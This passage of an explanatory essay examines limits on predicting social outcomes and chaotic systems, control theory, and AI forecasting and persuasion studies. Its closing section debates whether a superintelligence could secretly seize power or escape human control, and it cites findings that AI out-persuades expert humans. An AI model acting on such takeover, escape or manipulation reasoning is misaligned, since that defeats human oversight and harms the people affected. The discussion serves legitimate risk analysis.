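A perfect forecaster has an R² of 1, and one who always predicts the average has an R² of 0. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. The typical error is 89 percent (√0.8) as large as the error from always predicting the average when R² is 0.2, and 97 percent as large when it is 0.05.

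A simple model with four variables did almost as well as the winners and better than many of the teams. It used the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status at the child's birth, plus the outcome or a close proxy measured at age 9. The teams used many different methods, but even their most divergent predictions were closer to each other than the best predictions were to the actual outcomes.

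The choice of method therefore mattered little, at least among the methods available in 2017. The contest predated today's language models, which bring much general knowledge about people to such tasks. The organisers had also removed genetic and geographic information to protect the families' privacy. Salganik and colleagues claim only to have measured how predictable six outcomes were from one dataset, and they expect other outcomes and data to give different results.

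### Where the errors came from

To find out what the algorithms had missed, researchers interviewed 40 of the families, including many whose children's grades were far from the best algorithm's predictions. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, divide the expected error into two parts:

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E(Y | X))²]

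Here Y is the child's grade average, X is everything the survey recorded about the child, and f(X) is the prediction. The first term on the right is irreducible error, the variation in Y among children with identical survey records. The second is learning error, the squared gap between the prediction and the true mean of Y for those children.

Suppose half the children with a certain record have a grade average of 2 and half have 3. The best prediction for each child is 2.5, which has a squared error of 0.25. An algorithm trained on too few such children might predict 2.8, which adds a learning error of 0.3², or 0.09. A superintelligence with the same records could remove the learning error but not the original 0.25.

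The interviews suggested where the irreducible error came from. Grade averages ran from 1 to 4, and the children's names are pseudonyms.

| Child | Predicted | Actual | What the algorithm could not see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charles | 3.15 | 1.75 | He spent that school term in the basement, often playing online games |
| Lola | 3.04 | 3.75 | A neighbour and her grandparents gave her a great deal of help |
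| Hennessey | 2.71 | 1.25 | She and her mother fought, which the survey recorded only as "not very close" |

Charles moved to the basement after age 9, when the survey data ended, so no survey by that age could have recorded the move. A better survey could have asked about Lola's relatives and neighbours or given Hennessey more answer choices, so those errors are irreducible only for someone limited to the existing data. But the interviews did not reveal any short list of extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions for everyone. The interviews also took place after the outcomes were known, and a researcher who looks hard enough can find a plausible reason for almost any surprising result.

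More data would not always improve predictions. *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, explains that more families would reduce only the learning error. More variables would reduce the irreducible error but could increase the learning error, because an algorithm would have more possible patterns to learn from the same number of families. Even if an expert cut the 12,942 variables to 1,000, an algorithm that considered only their separate and pairwise effects would have to estimate 500,500 quantities from 2,121 training families.

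A low score can therefore have several causes, and researchers can tell them apart by changing one part of the task at a time.

| Cause of a low score | What would raise the score |
|---|---|
| Too few people to learn from | More people with the same variables |
| Missing variables | New kinds of information about the same people |
| Coarse or inaccurate answers | More precise measurement of the same things |
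| Events after the data end | A shorter gap between the data and the outcome |
| Uncertainty that no observer could remove | Nothing |

The last cause is the hardest to establish, because the score might fail to improve only because nobody has tried the right variable. Repeating the same situation many times to see whether the outcome changed would give stronger evidence, but nobody can repeat a person's childhood under the same conditions.

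### Repeating the same situation

Researchers have come closer to doing this with songs. In *Experimental study of inequality and unpredictability in an artificial cultural market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts set up a website, now known as Music Lab, where more than 14,000 people could listen to and download 48 unfamiliar songs. Some participants saw the songs without any download counts. The researchers divided the rest at random among eight separate groups, and each person could see how often earlier members of their own group had downloaded each song.

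The groups had the same songs and all started with no downloads, but different songs became hits in different groups, so no analysis of the songs alone could have predicted the winners in each group. The experiment doesn't rule out that someone who knew each participant's tastes and order of arrival could have done better. The best songs, as judged by people who saw no download counts, rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the others. Displaying the counts more prominently made success more unequal and less predictable.

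In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (2016), Martin, Hofman and colleagues studied a similar question with far more data. They tried to predict how often people on Twitter would share a link, using only information available before someone posted it. Their data covered 852 million tweets by about 51 million users in February 2015.

| Information used | R² |
|---|---|
| The content of the tweet, including how earlier tweets of the link had done | below 0.05 |
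| Basic facts about the user, such as number of followers | about 0.2 |
| These facts, the user's topics and the user's past success | 0.42 |
| The same, for the 183 million tweets with complete information | up to 0.48 |

With so many tweets, the sample was probably large enough. A user's past success alone predicted nearly as well as all the information together. Martin and colleagues took this as a sign that much of the remaining variation was random, though they could not rule out that better variables existed.

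Martin and colleagues then simulated the spread of posts through an artificial network of 7 million users. They could repeat the same situation exactly, so they ran 1,000 cascades for each combination of starting user and infectiousness, a measure of how readily a post spreads. If every post was equally infectious, a forecaster who knew the starting user and the infectiousness could reach an R² of about 0.93. If infectiousness varied by 15 percent between posts, the best possible score fell to 0.60, even when the forecaster knew each post's infectiousness exactly. They think this is because the more infectious posts have larger and much more variable audiences.

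Small errors in the forecaster's knowledge also made predictions much less accurate. In one set of simulations, increasing the error in the estimated infectiousness from 20 to 30 percent lowered the best possible R² from 0.8 to below 0.6.

These ceilings depend on what the simulated forecaster knows. The program decided at random whether each user would pass a post on. A superintelligence that knew real users' interests and when they were online could predict some of those decisions, so its ceiling would be higher. Even without such knowledge, a forecaster who waits to see how a post does at first can predict its final audience much better than one who forecasts before anyone posts it. Martin and colleagues excluded forecasts based on early results because they wanted to know whether anyone could design a successful post in advance.

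### Large groups and single lives

Groups can differ in predictable ways even when individual outcomes are almost unpredictable. *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans* (Breen and Seltzer, 2026) used the 1940 US census to predict how long 121,000 men born in 1910 would live. Men with college degrees lived nearly three years longer on average than men with only elementary schooling. But the best model, which used education, income, race, occupation and other census information, explained only 1.3% of the variance in lifespan (R² = 0.013).

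A calculation shows how both results can be true. Suppose two groups of equal size have average lifespans three years apart, and lifespans within each group have a standard deviation of 8 years. Each group's average is 1.5 years from the overall average, so the variance explained by group is 1.5², or 2.25. The variance within the groups is 8², or 64. The total variance is therefore 66.25, and the R² is 2.25/66.25, or about 0.03.

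The sample was large, so similar records for more men would probably not have helped much. The missing information was a more serious problem. Breen and Seltzer had no medical data, and their records described the men at age 29 or 30, at least 34 years before they died. Their result limits what anyone could predict from a census form, but it doesn't limit what a superintelligence could predict from a recent medical examination.

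Better data help, though probably less than many people would expect. Breen and Seltzer cite a study of older Americans' medical insurance claims in which even the patients at highest risk had less than a 25 percent chance of dying within a year. They also discuss life2vec, a model by Savcisens and colleagues that treats the events in a person's life somewhat as a language model treats words. It used Danish government records to predict which adults below old age would die within four years, and scored 0.41 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Breen and Seltzer call this a modest ability to identify deaths, especially since the model could use people's ages. Older people are much more likely to die, so a model can do fairly well on such tasks with little information beyond age.

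Some outcomes are easier to predict. Breen and Seltzer report that another study used 4,000 variables to predict people's social and economic status in midlife and reached an R² of about 0.5. These studies differ too much in their data and methods for a strict ranking, but they don't support the idea that human lives have a single level of predictability.

### A test of whether AI can do better

In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote the Fragile Families paper, and Sayash Kapoor expected that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interest. They thought that both tasks had a high irreducible error and that people were already close to the limit. Like Barak and Edelman's claim about company strategy, this is a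 claim about how much room there is to improve on human performance, and competitions between people and AI can test it.

In September 2026, news outlets reported that an AI had won a seasonal Metaculus Cup, a tournament in which participants on the Metaculus website estimate the chances of future events. The result is evidence that AI forecasters can compete with good human ones. It is much weaker evidence that they are meaningfully better, because first place in one tournament can depend partly on luck.

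Suppose two forecasters answer many questions about events that each have a 70 percent chance of happening. One always says 70 percent and the other always says 65. A common score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. The better forecaster's average score is 0.21 and the other's is 0.2125, where lower is better. This difference would reach two standard errors after about 1,300 independent questions. If the weaker forecaster always said 50 percent, about 84 questions would be enough.

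The example also shows why a tournament win does not disprove a low limit on accuracy. The forecaster who says 70 percent has a large average error but cannot reduce it without more information. If human experts and AI systems were both close to this limit, they would take turns winning tournaments by small margins. Repeated wins by a wide margin would be strong evidence that people had been further from the limit than Narayanan and Kapoor thought. Their prediction was also specifically about geopolitical events, and they considered teams of trained people harder to beat than individuals. An AI could finish ahead of every individual in a tournament and still do worse than the combined forecast of a good team.

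The evidence on persuasion is a more direct challenge. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The donations show that AI changed people's behavior as well as their stated beliefs. Together, these results are evidence that it is possible to be considerably more persuasive than skilled humans are.

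But giving to charity is not clearly against a donor's interest, since many people do it willingly and are glad afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor made this point in their essay about an earlier test, in which people could donate a small bonus to charity. The new study refutes the idea that expert humans are near the limit of persuasion in general, but it does not show whether AI is much better than people at getting someone to do something harmful to themselves. Researchers could not ethically test this with serious harm, so evidence might have to come from real cases, such as by comparing frauds run by AI with those run by people.

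The study also bears on AI Impacts' suggestion that chaos in the brain makes people hard to manipulate. The AI was more persuasive on average than experts without having an exact copy of anyone's brain. Individual responses may still sometimes be unpredictable, as Heninger and Johnson claim, because an average can rise a great deal while each person's answer remains uncertain. The average also doesn't show whether an AI could gain precise, lasting control over a chosen person, which is the kind of manipulation Heninger and Johnson think chaos makes harder.

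## Whether an agent that cannot predict can still control

In the pinball essay, Heninger argues that chaos limits a player's skill, because a player who cannot predict what will happen cannot plan a strategy that works consistently. Critics accept that nobody can predict many bounces but deny that a limit on skill follows. They argue that a player only has to score, not forecast the ball's path, and can watch the ball and respond to it.

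### Keeping the ball out of the chaos

The critics' main evidence is Heninger's own description of expert pinball play. Professionals catch the ball with the flippers, the levers at the bottom of the table, and aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns the ball to the flippers. They avoid the parts of the table where the ball's motion is chaotic. Heninger finds the result rather boring, and guesses that designers make some ramps release extra balls to bring the chaos back.

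One critic replied that this example refutes the essay. Heninger calculated the path of a ball that nobody is playing, and that calculation can't show how many points a player could score. According to the critic, the best players can go for days without losing a ball and stop only because they are tired. In some games, the only limit on the score is the largest number the software can store.

Chaos still limits these players, because it rules out shots that might otherwise be worth taking. They lose little if the table has a predictable way to score, and a lot if every shot sends the ball among the disks.

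The critic also argued that speed, prediction and force can substitute for one another. Suppose a player wants to keep the ball within 1 millimetre of a chosen path between Heninger's disks, and can nudge it with a magnet under the table. The error grows fivefold at each bounce, so the more bounces pass between nudges, the more precise the player's measurements must be.

| Bounces between nudges | Precision needed |
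|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 millimetres |
| 2 | 0.04 millimetres |
| 4 | 1.6 micrometres |
| 8 | 2.6 nanometres |
| 12 | about a twenty-fifth of an atom's width |

A player who measures the ball's position with ordinary callipers and nudges it after every bounce could control it indefinitely, far beyond the point where its path can be predicted. Frequent nudges can also be smaller. If the player always knows the position to 0.1 millimetres, the ball strays by 0.5 millimetres in one bounce but by 12.5 millimetres in three, so a player who waits for three bounces has to push it 25 times as far.

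A controller that acts fast enough can sometimes work without measurements. A pendulum balanced upside down normally falls over, but a motor can keep it up by vibrating its pivot up and down fast enough, without detecting which way it is leaning. For a 20-centimetre pendulum whose pivot moves 1 centimetre each way, about 32 vibrations a second are enough.

### Controlling chaos with small nudges

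*Controlling Chaos* (Ott, Grebogi and Yorke, 1990) described a general way to hold a chaotic system close to a regular motion. Such a system typically has infinitely many possible repeating motions. Small errors grow, so it never settles into any of them, but it comes close to each from time to time. The controller waits until the system is close to the chosen motion, then keeps it there with small changes to an adjustable quantity, such as a voltage.

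The logistic map is simple enough to show the arithmetic. With an adjustable coefficient r, the rule is x → rx(1 − x), which is chaotic at r = 3.9. If x is exactly 2.9/3.9, or about 0.744, it stays there. If x is above this fixed point by a small error e, and the controller changes r by Δr, the error at the next step is approximately

−1.9e + 0.19Δr

Without control, the error grows 1.9-fold and changes sign at each step. Adding ten times the error to r cancels it. In the table, the versions with and without control both start at 0.75.

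| Step | x without control | Change in r | x with control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7500 | +0.064 | 0.7500 |
| 1 | 0.7313 | −0.003 | 0.7433 |
| 2 | 0.7664 | 0.000 | 0.7436 |
| 3 | 0.6981 | 0.000 | 0.7436 |
| 4 | 0.8219 | 0.000 | 0.7436 |

The controller never has to forecast more than one step ahead, but it must wait until x is near the fixed point and then keep making corrections. *Persistence of Li-Yorke chaos in systems with relay* (2017) uses this map to set the timing of the forces on simulated oscillators and lets the controller change r by at most 0.08. The controller can therefore act only when x is within about 0.008 of the fixed point, which would happen about once in 55 steps if x were spread evenly over its range. In the simulation, regular motion appeared about 67 steps after the controller was switched on. Chaos returned about 54 steps after the control ended, roughly as long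 as a rounding error in the sixteenth decimal place would take to grow to 0.1.

In *The Control of Dynamical Systems*, changes of at most 0.1 percent to the parameter r held a logistic map with r = 3.8 on five different repeating patterns in turn, for 2,000 steps each. The smaller the changes, the longer the map takes to settle into a pattern. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015) describes this slow convergence as the drawback of such small changes.

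An agent can make a chaotic system reach a chosen state sooner by nudging it. A nudge grows just as an error does, so the horizon formula also gives the time a nudge needs to have a large effect. In the logistic map at r = 4, changing x by one part in a million can move it to almost any part of its range about 20 steps later. Shinbrot, Ott and colleagues (1992) used this sensitivity to direct chaotic systems rapidly to a chosen state, and their procedure worked even with noise. An agent using a single nudge would have to predict all 20 steps, but one that could make corrections along the way would not.

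Ott and colleagues argued that chaos can be an advantage, because small adjustments to a chaotic system can select any of a large number of motions. The same adjustments to a system that already repeats can change its motion only slightly. They speculated that the brain may need chaos for this kind of flexibility.

The method also does not require the system's equations, because a controller can find the repeating motions, the growth rates and the effect of an adjustment from recorded measurements. Within a year, experimenters had used the method to switch a physical system at will between two of its repeating motions.

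Noise makes control less reliable. If the noise never exceeds a certain size, the system remains near the chosen motion. Occasional larger disturbances push it away from that motion, and it wanders until it happens to come close again. If such disturbances are frequent, Ott and colleagues consider the method ineffective.

A controller can tolerate more noise if its goal is less ambitious. *Partial control of chaos* (2018) considers a logistic map with r = 5, where any x between about 0.28 and 0.72 leaves the range from 0 to 1 at the next step and never returns. Random disturbances change r by up to 0.6 at each step, and the controller can change it by only 0.5. The controller can still keep x in the range forever if x starts in one of several safe stretches. It only has to make x land in some safe stretch each time, so it doesn't have to cancel each disturbance. Similarly, the pinball professional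 doesn't need the ball to follow a particular path, as long as it comes back to the flippers.

### How much information control needs

Control has its own limit, which no amount of intelligence can remove. Suppose a controller knows only that x is somewhere in a narrow interval around the fixed point at 0.744. After one step, the interval is 1.9 times as wide. A measurement of R bits can distinguish at most 2^R cases, so it can divide the interval into 2^R parts and show which part contains x. The uncertainty stays small only if 2^R is greater than 1.9, which means

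R > log₂ 1.9 ≈ 0.93 bits per step

This is an example of the data-rate theorem. *Data Rate Theorem for Stabilization Over Time-Varying Feedback Channels* (Minero, Franceschetti and colleagues, 2009) explains it for linear systems, in which errors grow by the same factor wherever the system is. *Topological Feedback Entropy and Nonlinear Stabilization* (Nair, Evans and colleagues, 2004) proved that it also applies near a fixed point of a nonlinear system. If errors grow in several directions, the minimum data rate is the sum of the base-2 logarithms of the growth factors.

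The same limit follows from counting actions. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (Kawan and Yüksel, 2019) points out that a controller with n bits of information can distinguish at most 2^n states, so it can choose among at most 2^n actions. The faster a system's possible states spread out, the more actions the controller needs to bring it back from every state it might have reached.

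Prediction and control need information at the same rate, but a controller can collect it along the way. In the logistic map at r = 4, errors double at each step, both near the fixed point at 0.75 and on average elsewhere, so each step makes one bit of earlier information useless. Forecasting the next thousand steps therefore takes about 1,000 bits at the start, which means measuring the initial value to some 300 decimal digits, and no instrument can do that. Holding x at 0.75 for a thousand steps also takes a little over 1,000 bits, but the controller needs only one or two at each step, which almost any instrument can supply.

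A controller that receives only slightly more than the minimum number of bits won't be very accurate if there is noise. Suppose r = 3.9 and noise widens the interval by d at every step. The interval settles at a width of 20d with one bit per step, 1.9d with two, and 1.1d with four. More bits help a great deal at first, but they can never make the interval narrower than d.

The minimum rate also depends on the goal. Nair and colleagues give the example of the tent map, which Lorenz used to idealise the peaks in his equations. Holding the map's value at its fixed point takes more than one bit per step, but keeping it between 0 and 1 takes no information because it never leaves that range. Similarly, keeping the upside-down pendulum upright takes no measurements because the vibration stops small leans from growing.

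Holding a system near a point is easier to analyse than bringing it there from any starting state. Kawan and Yüksel warn that approximations based on small errors work well for holding the system near the point but hardly at all for bringing it there. The figure of 0.93 bits therefore applies once x is close to 0.744, and a controller may need a quite different number of bits to get it there.

### Spacecraft, plasma and weather

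NASA used the sensitivity of three-body motion to send a spacecraft to a comet. ISEE-3 had orbited a point between the Earth and the Sun since 1978 and had only a little fuel left. Small engine burns sent it on a looping path that passed the Moon five times, the last time about 120 kilometres above the surface. The Moon's gravity provided most of the change in speed, and in September 1985 ISEE-3 became the first spacecraft to visit a comet. The route required long, accurate forecasts and corrections along the way. Both were possible because the motion is slow enough that errors took weeks or months to become large.

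Fusion plasmas leave a controller much less time to react. A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that holds very hot plasma in place with magnetic fields. Some of the most useful plasma shapes are unstable, and without control the plasma would hit the wall within milliseconds. In 2022, Google DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center reported that a neural network trained in a simulator had controlled the plasma in a real tokamak by adjusting 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. Conventional controllers already did this without being especially intelligent, because they were fast enough. But both kinds of controller hold only the plasma's overall shape, position and current. The turbulence inside is still unpredictable and still carries heat out of the plasma.

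Controlling the weather would be far harder. In 2022, the meteorologists Takemasa Miyoshi and Qiwen Sun tested the idea on Lorenz's three equations. A solution circles one of two centres for a while and then switches unpredictably to the other, tracing a path shaped like a butterfly's two wings. Miyoshi and Sun kept it on one wing by forecasting whether it was about to switch and, if so, giving it a small push. Longer forecasts reduced the force they needed, to the point where the pushes were less than 3 percent as large as the errors in their measurements. But the simulated controller had the exact equations and could push all three variables, advantages that nobody has with the real atmosphere.

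People mostly deal with unpredictable weather by limiting the harm it does. They build solid roofs without knowing when the next storm will come. The critic of the pinball essay gave the longer-term example of a government changing its tax and insurance rules decades in advance so that fewer people live on exposed coasts. This would reduce the damage from hurricanes that no one can yet forecast.

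A long forecast is less valuable to a user who can adapt easily. Suppose demand for bread changes unpredictably each day, typically by one crate. A baker who decides each morning how much to bake has an average squared error of 1. For a baker who must choose a fixed daily amount for the next ten days, the average squared error rises from 1 on the first day to 10 on the last, with a mean of 5.5 over the period. A perfect ten-day forecast would be valuable to the second baker, but the first would gain nothing from knowing demand beyond the current day.

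Real decisions usually fall between these extremes, because changing course is possible but costs something. Using a mathematical model of such decisions, the economists Antony Millner and Daniel Heyen found in 2021 that short-range forecasts can matter much more than long-range ones, even when adjustment is expensive and the distant future is very uncertain. The result would not apply to a decision that no one can revise, such as where to bury nuclear waste permanently.

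### Where control fails

An agent with good measurements may still be unable to control a system because it has no way to act on it. Suppose the atmosphere had a million independent patterns of error, each doubling once a day. The data-rate theorem would require only about 12 bits a second, which a slow telephone connection could carry. But the agent would also need a way to influence all of those patterns, perhaps with equipment spread over much of the planet.

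Delay makes control harder too. Near the fixed point of the logistic map, an error grows about 25-fold in five steps and about 600-fold in ten. If a correction takes ten steps to arrive, a disturbance of just over one part in 100,000 grows beyond the 0.008 window before the controller can respond. *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits* (Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis, 1994) describes a controller for systems that change as fast as the equipment can react, or faster. The controller calculates each adjustment one or more cycles before it is due. An agent therefore has to predict as far ahead as its own delay, but no further, however long the task lasts.

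Missing measurements can have a similar effect. Minero and colleagues studied controllers whose connection to the system varies at random. If errors grow 1.9-fold per step, each missed measurement multiplies the squared error by 1.9², or about 3.6. When more than about 28 percent of measurements (one in 3.6) are lost at random, the average squared error of a linear system grows without limit, even if every measurement that arrives is perfect. An agent that loses contact completely faces the same limits as any other forecaster.

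Other agents can also undo a controller's work. Someone who opens a window to make a room colder tomorrow will fail if the thermostat turns up the heating. A reader of Heninger and Johnson's introductory post argued that controllers with faster feedback can cancel the effects of a much more intelligent agent, unless that agent can disable them or keep intervening. This strengthens AI Impacts' objection to the story about a boxed AI and a tone of voice, because people pursuing their own plans would correct many of the resulting disturbances.

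A rival can also choose at random. In rock-paper-scissors, someone who follows the rolls of a fair die wins, loses and draws equally often on average against any opponent, including a superintelligence. Randomness stops protecting a choice once the opponent can see it in time to respond. A robot hand built at the University of Tokyo wins every round by watching the human's hand with a high-speed camera and forming the winning shape before a person can notice the delay. Randomness also doesn't help someone whose options are all bad.

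### Whether a ceiling on prediction protects people

These examples leave open whether limits on prediction would help people against a hostile superintelligence. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala considers the argument that intelligence has limited value in an unpredictable world, because the number of possibilities to consider grows very quickly with the length of a plan and errors accumulate. Sotala accepts that these limits are real but argues that their existence does not show that humans are close to them. He concludes that AI could still improve substantially on human intelligence.

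Sotala treats intelligence as an ability to predict, but an intelligent agent only has to predict which of its actions will best further its goals. This can be much easier than predicting everything that will follow. A professional pinball player knows that catching the ball is a good idea without knowing where it would have gone otherwise.

Feedback also determines how good people become at a task. Sotala cites a 1992 survey by the psychologist James Shanteau, in which weather forecasters, test pilots and chess masters were among the experts who perform well, and clinical psychologists, parole officers and stockbrokers were among those who perform badly. Weather forecasters face the same kind of task every day and soon find out whether they were right. The second group may perform badly because they get too little feedback, because the outcomes are inherently unpredictable, or both. A better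 reasoner could outperform them only to the extent that too little feedback is the cause, and an AI that received equally little feedback might also struggle to learn.

The reader of Heninger and Johnson who distinguished headroom from omniscience also noted that people have travelled to the Moon and survived in Antarctica with brains that may be partly chaotic. The reader thought that whatever makes such achievements possible must be systematic, since chaos contributes nothing useful that a random number generator could not. If so, a computer program could in principle work the same way and do it better.

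Other critics say that the chaos argument, if sound, would also show that humans cannot carry out ambitious plans, which is false. In its simplest form, the argument is that plans require prediction, that chaos is common and makes prediction impossible, and that a superintelligence therefore could not carry out ambitious plans. A conclusion about superintelligence alone requires the further premise that people have already found nearly all the predictable structure in the world. That premise is hard to defend, because people are still making discoveries and expect to make many more.

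This objection defeats the simplest form of the argument, but not everything Heninger and Johnson claim. They argue that ceilings are low in some domains, and those limits could still matter if a conflict between people and a superintelligence depended mainly on those domains. Neither they nor their critics have shown whether such a conflict would.

A commenter on the pinball essay defended the idea that intelligence has limits with a comparison to Go, a board game in which a weaker player can start with extra stones. Even a perfect player would lose to an average one with enough extra stones. By this argument, people might stay safe by keeping control of resources, such as factories and laboratories, without matching an AI's intelligence. Another commenter replied that this does not reassure people who expect AI developers to give their systems as many resources as they can.

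Defenders can also point out that feedback is not always available. Suppose a plan has ten steps, and each works 90 percent of the time. If the first failure ends the plan, the plan succeeds about 35 percent of the time. If the agent can notice each failure and retry that step once, the plan succeeds about 90 percent of the time. An AI trying to seize power secretly might be unable to rehearse, because a failed attempt would alert people. It would then depend much more on prediction than a pinball player does.

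Developing new technology raises a similar difficulty. The commenter who made the comparison to Go argued that an AI could not develop advanced nanotechnology by computation alone and would need many laboratory experiments. The other commenter replied that people can design an mRNA vaccine in two days, but acknowledged that testing, making and approving one may take a year or more. Much of that time goes into finding out whether the design works, and a better designer could shorten it only by making fewer mistakes or finding faster tests.

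Having only one attempt could also hurt people. If a superintelligence escaped human control and did permanent damage, people could not learn from the failure and try again. They would have needed to predict its behavior in advance, and long-range prediction is difficult.

Measurements of AI progress mostly use tasks with plenty of feedback. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do a task that the model completes successfully 50% of the time. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, estimated its horizon at at least 16 hours, and warned that the test tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons.

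This horizon is different from a prediction horizon because, in a typical software task, the model can run its code, read the error messages and correct its mistakes without having to foresee the whole 16 hours of work. Chaos gives no particular reason for these horizons to stop growing, and their growth does not show that AI can forecast chaotic systems further ahead. Their growth is also weak evidence about how well AI would do the work of the chief executives Barak and Edelman discuss, who rarely get to try the same decision twice.
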